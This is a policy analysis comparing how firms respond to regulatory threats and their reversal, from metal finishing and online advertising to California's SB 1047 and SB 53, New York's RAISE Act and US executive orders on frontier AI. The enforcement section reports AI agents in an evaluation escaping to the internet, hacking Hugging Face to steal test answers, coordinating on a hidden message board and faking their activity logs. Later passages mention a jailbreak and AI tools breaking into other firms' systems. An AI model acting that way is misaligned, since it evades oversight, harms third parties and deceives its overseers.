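The only figures from after the exemption, for 2003, show emissions falling by another 18%. One year of data is weak evidence, especially as a few heavy polluters dominate the average, but metal finishers' emissions did not rebound immediately once the regulatory threat was gone. This is what one would expect where restraint is hard to undo, since plants that had already changed their solvents or equipment had little to gain by changing back.

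Firms also differ in how well they can respond to a threat. The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (2018) describes what companies did after the EPA introduced the Clean Power Plan, a rule to limit carbon emissions from power plants. In energy, utilities and materials, companies with a dedicated climate manager became two to three times more likely to take part in voluntary carbon disclosure. They also scored 8 to 18 points higher for how much they disclosed than companies in the same sector without one. The rule can't explain all of this, because companies that appoint climate managers probably care more about disclosure anyway. Disclosing emissions is also much cheaper than cutting them.

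### Promises made under threat

A threat may persuade more firms to make promises but not to keep them. Short and Toffel examined this problem in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using data on US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

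The surveillance finding fits the simple view that pressure produces restraint, but the finding about explicit threats does not. One explanation is that threats attract insincere promises. A firm that signs up to placate a regulator can do so without intending to change its behavior, whereas one that signs up unprompted probably wanted to change anyway. A threat may also weaken a firm's sense that it is acting on principle.

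Threats can still increase restraint overall. In an invented example, 80 of 100 firms make a promise under threat and half of them keep it, while only 30 make it without the threat and 80% of those keep it. With the threat, 40 firms restrain themselves instead of 24, although the number of broken promises also rises from 6 to 40. Anyone who judges the threat by the number of promises will therefore overestimate both its benefit and the damage when it goes away and the least sincere firms stop promising.

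Surveillance also puts a different kind of pressure on firms than the threat of new rules does. A plant covered by the Clean Air Act must already obey a law, and an inspector can visit next month. The threat of a rule may lead a firm to make a promise, but it doesn't give anyone the job of checking whether the firm keeps it.

### Online advertising after 2000

Online advertising is a closer parallel to the AI reversals, because the prospect of a law helped create a self-regulatory scheme and then faded. In the late 1990s, network advertisers placed adverts on many unrelated websites. They used cookies, small files stored in a visitor's browser, to record what each visitor looked at and build a profile. Most people did not know these companies existed.

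In spring 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, invited the companies to discuss self-regulation. In November they announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), and by July 2000 nine of them had signed its principles. The signatories agreed to tell people about the profiling, let them refuse it, and keep identifiable medical and financial data out of it. An independent body would enforce the principles. If the companies could not find one within six months, they would pay for audits and publish the results.

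The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised the scheme but still asked Congress for a law. NAI members made up more than 90% of the industry, measured by revenue and adverts served, and only a law could bind the rest. The commission also warned that self-regulation could not deal with bad actors, new entrants or companies that dropped out. Its proposed law would have offered a safe harbour, under which companies that followed an approved industry code would count as complying. That gave members an extra reason to keep to the code, but only while they expected the law to pass.

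One commissioner, Orson Swindle, dissented. He thought the industry had done well and that the call for legislation would discourage companies from regulating themselves. In his view, a company that expects a law regardless of its conduct gains nothing by acting early. The opposite worry is that companies lose their reason for restraint when the threat of a law fades.

Congress never passed the law. Dixon (2007), in *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a report for the advocacy group World Privacy Forum, found that the scheme had only two members left in 2002 and 2003. She attributes this to the companies' belief that the pressure for reform had eased. The scheme later had associate members, which did not have to follow its principles.

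Enforcement became less visible too. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, handled complaints about NAI members. Its report for March 2002 listed 30 complaints about the cookie that was supposed to let people opt out of profiling. By December 2004 TRUSTe reported only the issues it had resolved, and from 2005 it gave only a total. By 2007 its reports contained nothing specific about the scheme. Dixon shows that the detailed complaint reports continued after most members had left, so the loss of pressure from Congress may not explain why the reports ended.

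The dot-com crash is a serious rival explanation for the fall in membership. Online advertising slumped in the same years, and companies that went bust or were bought would have left the scheme whatever Congress did. Dixon was also writing to persuade the FTC that self-regulation had failed. Her membership count is easy to check, but we can't tell from nine companies in a collapsing market how many would have stayed if a law had still been likely. The crash also casts doubt on Swindle's prediction, since the decline followed the FTC's call for a law as closely as it followed the loss of interest in passing one.

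Later events give the threat explanation some support. The FTC held a town hall on behavioural advertising in November 2007 and then published draft principles. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed them in its comments to the agency as a "clear signal" that the existing scheme was inadequate (CDT, 2008). According to ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules*, the NAI was by then holding several calls a week with its members to revise its own principles. Its director thought a wider scope could bring membership above one hundred. The NAI issued a new code in 2008, and another trade body, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, produced one as well.

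The advertising market had recovered by then, which would have helped membership anyway, but the recovery doesn't explain why the NAI rewrote its code at that point after leaving it unchanged for seven years. The NAI seems to have responded even to fairly mild pressure, since the FTC's draft was a guide to self-regulation rather than a proposed law.

Like the NAI, other self-regulatory bodies lost momentum. A later history by the World Privacy Forum found that most of those set up in the first wave of online privacy schemes had disappeared.

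### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI is more like network advertising in 2000 than metal finishing. A handful of companies account for most of the activity, and governments threaten them as a group. Their small number makes coordination easier, but each company still has a reason to leave the effort to the others. The FTC's argument about the missing 10% applies more strongly to AI if a single careless developer could cause the worst harm.

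The metal finishing industry had about 3,400 establishments, most of them very small. The EPA dropped its threat against them because half of the independent shops would have closed. Companies that spend billions on computing can hardly claim that a requirement to test their models would force them to close, so a government that backs down will usually have some other reason.

Pollution control differs from AI safety most in what outsiders can measure. An economist can add up a factory's toxic releases in pounds and compare them with last year's. An AI developer's safety effort has no comparable unit, and although outsiders can count the tests it publishes or the commitments in its safety framework, they can't tell from those counts how much care went into the tests or how far the risk fell. Researchers therefore can't simply repeat the pollution studies for AI, even with better data on regulatory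 threats.

The NAI also shows that a published commitment can be misleading. Its principles stayed the same from 2000 to 2007, while most of the founding members left and advertisers adopted tracking methods that the principles' drafters had not anticipated. Similarly, a safety framework that is unchanged after a regulatory reversal is weak evidence that the developer is as careful as before.

Few consumers had heard of the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), so a company could leave it with little consequence. Journalists and rivals would notice if OpenAI or Google left the September 2026 accord. That publicity may keep AI companies in voluntary schemes for longer, but it gives them less reason to do good work where outsiders can't see it.

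The NAI took up to two years to shrink to two members, and TRUSTe's reporting took several more to fade out. If AI developers respond at a similar pace, it is still early to look for effects of the EU's postponement, which took effect only in the summer of 2026. More time has passed since the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024, but new state laws arrived in that period.

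## The veto of California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The veto of SB 1047 is the oldest of the four reversals, and the bill's successor took effect in January 2026, so developers have had time to learn what the veto meant in practice. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### What the bill required and who fought over it

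The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, make it possible to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. The developer then had to follow the plan and publish a redacted copy. The plan had to deal with "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks and other crimes by the model that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

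SB 1047 would have required developers to test a model before release and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year from 2026. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The cost of the general duty to take "reasonable care" was the hardest to estimate. To decide whether a developer had met that duty, a court could compare the developer's safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models. One company's better safeguards might therefore have raised the legal standard for its rivals.

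SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For later violations, the limit would have been 30%. The maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million for the smallest covered model, and $100 million and $300 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. A company that failed to publish its plan would not have faced these fines unless the failure caused such harm or posed such a threat.

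Wiener had already softened the bill. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, he had removed a power to sue companies for negligent safety practices before any catastrophe, along with a planned enforcement division in the state's technology department. He made changes on the advice of Anthropic and others, and Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it.

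Politicians of Newsom's own party were divided too. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. One opponent, Representative Zoe Lofgren, wanted Congress to handle the issue. Supporters included Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety, prominent AI researchers and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Newsom told the paper that it was the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". If that was even partly true, developers could not have been sure of the outcome, so they learned something from the veto.

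### How a developer could read the veto message

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on size and cost, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. He thought a law should consider whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

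Newsom still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He promised to work with the legislature and others on a way forward, "including legislation and regulation". The same day, he announced that three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help the state develop guardrails.

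Developers could see that Newsom had publicly committed himself to regulating, which made it awkward for him to do nothing, but also that he had required any California rule to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That condition is harder to meet with a strict rule than a mild one. There is little evidence about catastrophes that have not happened yet, so a ban on releasing dangerous models is difficult to justify. A rule that makes companies disclose their tests and report incidents is much easier to justify, because it produces the evidence.

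So the same message could leave the chance of a rule unchanged, or even raise it, while lowering the expected strictness. Suppose a developer had put the chance of SB 1047 becoming law at 50% and the cost of complying at $60 million, with no other California rule in prospect. After the veto it expects a disclosure law instead, with a chance of 80% and a cost of $10 million. Leaving aside enforcement and delay, its expected constraint has dropped from $30 million to $8 million, even though it now thinks regulation more likely. (These numbers are invented.)

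The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted the reasons Newsom gave for the veto. He pointed out that Newsom had worried weeks earlier about a "chilling effect" on the industry, and now objected that the bill left smaller models alone. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. He still expected California to regulate particular uses of AI, as the EU does, and thought such rules would burden the industry more than SB 1047 while doing nothing about catastrophic risk.

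### No limits, or more states?

Wiener said that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. This was nearly true at the time, although Biden's order still required some reporting about the largest models. The scientist and author Gary Marcus told KQED that the veto signalled to Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos" and probably get away with it. But he also thought the bill's value was mostly symbolic by then, which makes it harder to see why losing it would embolden anyone so much.

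Lawyers at Orrick forecast that more states would legislate after the veto. Their forecast covered the next few years, so it is consistent with Wiener's complaint about the present. A company about to release a model had reason to care mostly about the present, but one deciding whether to build a security system that would take two years to finish had reason to consider Orrick's forecast.

The timing only partly supports Wiener's claim that the debate itself had made the major labs get specific about their protections. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so the bill can't have prompted those, though it may have prompted later additions. A year after the veto, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) included a finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers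 were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Wiener and his colleagues still thought a law was necessary, whatever commitments the debate had produced.

### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom's experts published their report in June 2025 and recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safeguards but have to disclose the evidence, and public bodies would get the means to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way out of a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act before they understand a fast-changing technology, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. This is a sympathetic account, co-written by Cuéllar, whom Newsom had named to help lead the state's effort and who has since moved to Anthropic.

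In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report. The bill had previously dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the new text as built on the recommendations of the governor's own group. That was clever politics, since Newsom would have found it embarrassing to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice. Developers now had better reason to expect a California law than at any time since the veto.

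The bill then became milder. A California Assembly committee analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

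SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. Each company decides how much to promise in its framework, but the law makes those promises binding. A company that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

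SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 had been its use of this kind of threshold, yet he signed SB 53 with one. The bills differed mainly in the burden they placed on developers. Mowshowitz was therefore right to distrust Newsom's stated objection, but wrong to expect that the next law would regulate uses of AI. A developer would have predicted SB 53 better by asking how much regulation Newsom would accept than by studying his reasons for the veto.

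### New York reaches a similar law without a veto

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same maximums that SB 1047 set for its smallest covered model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

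The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with language similar to California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, describes pressure from the technology industry and quotes Hochul's aim of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

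New York did keep some stricter features. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can add detail to the law without another legislative vote, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change most of the duties it imposes.

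Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Orrick's lawyers were right that more states would legislate, but New York, at least, took its final terms from the milder bill that followed the veto. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Hochul might have matched New York's law to that stricter one instead.

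| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations | As in SB 53 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow; must meet a standard of reasonable care | Write, publish and follow; company sets the content | Write, publish and follow |
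| Ban on releasing a model | Yes, if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Shutdown ability | Compulsory | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; company must describe its use of outside assessors | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
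| Public body | Attorney general and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | Plans from January 2025; audits and the main fines from January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 on two points. A large developer that doesn't publish its framework can be fined even if nobody is in danger. SB 53 also has no minimum training cost, so a model can't fall outside the law just because computing gets cheaper. Neither point comes close to making up for the loss of SB 1047's audits and ban on release, or for the smaller fines. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation is one hundredth of what it would have been under SB 1047.

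SB 53 probably added little burden for a company that already had a good safety framework. It mostly prevents the company from ignoring that framework later. The law requires more of large developers that had published little, but even they can comply by promising very little, because SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not compare developers with their rivals.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an internal evaluation at OpenAI exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board that agents were using, and about 700 joined the attack.

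OpenAI did not have to tell the state about any of this, according to the officials who administer SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law's final text counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

The attorney general could still argue that the incident was reportable. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty. The attorney general would have to show, however, that the deception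 had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed, but it did not have to injure anyone.

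The public learned what had happened from OpenAI and from investigators at two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI gave limited access. The investigators could examine only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, well before it began. They also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards had been. SB 1047 would have given an auditor a legal right to see unredacted material, including what the auditor needed to judge whether OpenAI had followed its safety plan.

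Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Her remark doesn't show that companies are breaking it, since much of what they send to the state is confidential and California's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until January 2027. New York can't enforce the RAISE Act before then.

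OpenAI and Newsom, the main opponents of SB 1047, have both since moved towards it. In August, OpenAI asked California to "expand safeguards" in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom signed a law that creates a certification for independent organizations that review AI models. He then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites AI agents defeating their companies' security protocols. The order revives parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

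The order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to require emergency shutoffs and how to place independent verifiers inside AI companies (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). It doesn't itself require developers to build anything. Meanwhile, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois asked the companies to agree on a voluntary safety pact of their own (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). All three legislators come from states with frontier laws, so they probably don't think those laws are enough.

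### What the veto changed in expected constraint

The veto removed the chance that California would bind frontier developers in 2025. It probably had much less effect on the chance of a law by 2027, because Newsom had committed to one and his experts gave Wiener a text that Newsom could sign. The three state laws are some evidence for this, but they don't prove that a developer should have foreseen them in October 2024. Congress considered blocking state AI laws in mid-2025, and if it had, the veto might have prevented binding state rules for years.

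Expected strictness fell much more. Some of that would have happened anyway, since Wiener had been softening SB 1047 for months before the veto and later lobbying weakened SB 53 further. But the veto showed developers roughly how strict a bill Newsom would sign, and Wiener had little reason to send him a stricter one while he remained governor. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a milder bill that is more likely to become law can increase restraint, so the fall in strictness doesn't by itself show that developers became less careful.

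The veto caused a shorter delay than its critics suggest. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The requirement to publish safety plans came one year later than it would have under SB 1047. SB 1047's main fines would have started in January 2026, the same month as SB 53's. The two-year estimate fits audits better, because SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026 and SB 53 still doesn't.

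The chance of enforcement is harder to judge, because nobody knows how well the Board of Frontier Models would have worked. SB 1047 would at least have given California auditors' reports, a longer list of reportable incidents and the power to seek much larger fines. Under SB 53 the state depends more on what companies choose to put in their frameworks and on employees who come forward. A developer that had expected SB 1047 to become law should therefore have lowered its estimates of both the chance of being caught and the size of the fine.

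After the 2026 incidents, developers have to take seriously the possibility that California will require shutdown controls and outside verifiers after all. Newsom's office told Mission Local that he and the legislature had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved. But he leaves office in January 2027, so any bill that comes out of his order will probably need his successor's signature.

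## The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the return of federal model testing

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the main federal duties on frontier developers came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed eleven months earlier. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Less than seventeen months later, his administration told one developer to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its newest models, a far heavier constraint than anything in Biden's order.

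### What Biden's order required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could also be put to dangerous uses. A company had to report how it was training such a model, how it was protecting the training from attack, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it guarded those weights.

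The order also required companies to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, and self-replication. A company that had run no tests had nothing to report, and section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a release.

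The duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would exceed 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act for most of this, as the law firm Covington (2023) noted. That Korean War-era law lets the president speed up and expand the supply of goods for national defence. A separate requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models rested on emergency powers over foreign threats, according to Biden's notice to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*).

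Only some of the order's reporting requirements were in effect by January 2025. Commerce had begun collecting information from developers in early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It never finished that rule or a separate one on foreign cloud customers. So the revocation ended a limited reporting duty and two unfinished rules.

Companies that already tested their models and guarded their weights probably needed little extra work to report this to Commerce. Developers had more reason to care about what the order might lead to. NIST's testing guidance could have become the standard that courts and insurers expected. The order also directed agencies to work towards making AI safety guidelines compulsory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and those rules could have affected developers whose customers had to follow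 them.

### Why an order commits a government so little

Biden's order depended on the next election and lasted less than fifteen months. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and defend the result in court. But an administration can simply stop enforcing a rule. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put export controls on model weights, in its last days. The Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A developer that had spent money preparing for either measure would have wasted some of it.

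Revoking an executive order, however, leaves the underlying statutes in place. The Defense Production Act and the export control laws gave Trump the same powers on 21 January 2025 as they had given Biden two days before. Revoking an order is therefore as weak a promise about future regulation as issuing one. Developers who took the revocation as a guarantee of freedom from regulation until 2029 were making the same mistake as those who had taken Biden's order as permanent.

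### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, stayed open after the revocation. Commerce had set it up within NIST soon after Biden signed the order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. These agreements were voluntary, like the commitments developers made to the White House in 2023, so they could continue without the order.

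In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in emphasis under Trump from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Early in 2026 Commerce announced further agreements with frontier developers to test models before release. By May, leading models were already going through voluntary testing at CAISI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*.

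Developers kept giving the government their models after the revocation, which is modest evidence against the claim that reversals end voluntary restraint. The revocation followed from an election and not from anything the developers had done, including their restraint. But testing places little burden on them and brings some benefits, such as access to government experts and a basis for claiming to be responsible. The early agreements also left out some frontier companies and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not provide for any public account of the tests. Outsiders can see that the testing continued but not whether it became more or less thorough.

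### Mythos and the order called off on 21 May

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, brought the White House back to model testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about cybersecurity, according to LeoDex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*. Bessent then took a large part in shaping AI policy, which may explain why the later draft order gave his department a leading role in fixing software vulnerabilities.

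Most of the draft dealt with the government's own computer systems. One section proposed a voluntary review, in which a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would set the threshold for that label with a classified test of hacking ability. The draft said that the section did not authorize compulsory licensing.

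According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

The opposition came largely from people close to Trump. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, phoned him that morning and reportedly raised a fear held by some in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Axios reports that some technology executives disliked the order, but it does not report what Zuckerberg and Musk told him. One of its sources attributed the decision mainly to Trump himself, who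 "just hates regulation".

Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), technology companies broadly supported testing, though some industry officials had asked for a 14-day window. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right thought the draft too weak and had urged Trump to make testing mandatory. The dispute therefore did not pit industry against government, and the developers that already tested with CAISI had the least to lose from a formal scheme.

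The length of the review period affected the government as much as the companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, the government would be reviewing six models at a time under a 90-day review, two under a 30-day review, and about one under a 14-day review.

### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

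Trump signed the order on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. Pompilio (2026) observed in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to the draft leaked in May. The main changes were a window of up to 30 days instead of 90 and a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. These changes seem unlikely to have answered the worry about licensing, since both versions had the same disclaimer. A developer watching from outside would have learned that a few conversations over twelve days could settle federal policy either way.

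After the government's 30 days, trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days for access. The developer and the government choose the partners together, according to the text in the Federal Register. The order sets no penalty for a developer that doesn't participate.

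The framework, due by 1 August, did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to the public. On 12 June, days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

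*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Sacks's and Anthropic's conflicting accounts of how serious the problem was. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that made a cyberweapon usable. He said the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter.

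The legal basis was doubtful too. Commerce had issued three advisory opinions since 2009 that treated remote use of software as something other than an export, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued. But the models went offline the same day, before any court could rule, so the legal doubts mattered less for a developer's planning than the speed.

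On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer said it would release its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The developer called this a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider release within weeks. Anthropic has since resumed releasing Fable models to the public.

| | EO 14110, section 4.2 | EO 14409, section 3 | Letter to Anthropic |
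|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Binding | Yes | No | Yes, on one company |
| Models | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What the developer does | Reports on training, security and test results | May give the government up to 30 days' access | Gets a licence before any foreign national has access |
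| Dangers in view | Biological weapons, hacking, influence on events, self-replication | Hacking | Hacking |
| Main legal power | Defense Production Act | None cited beyond the president's general authority | Export control law |

The disclaimer in the June order covers only the section on model review, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. After the letter, other developers deciding whether to join the voluntary review knew that the government could block a model by other means and was willing to do so. Their situation resembles the one in Segerson and Miceli's model, where a firm accepts a voluntary agreement because waiting might cost it more. Carrying out a threat against one company can also make the next one give in, as in Dal Bó and colleagues' model of reputation. The other developer's staged release fits both models, although it may have agreed for other reasons.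 The government reportedly had no plans to send similar letters about comparable models from other companies.

### A framework that only some developers have read

In late July, it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The confirmation came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On 4 August, officials briefed leading companies, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp,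 Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) then revealed one of the framework's exemptions.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the text by the time CBS News reported in September that it was still secret. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues for the group that the government set up the process without any legal authority and now chooses which companies may release their products. The claim about legal authority is less damaging than it sounds, because the government needs little authority to accept help that companies offer. The complaint has more force if companies believe that refusing could bring a letter like Anthropic's.

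The lawsuit has produced almost no readable text. The government first released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, and *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of that release. On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records (60 pages) in full, mostly citing national security and commercial confidentiality. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) found no court ruling on those justifications as of early November.

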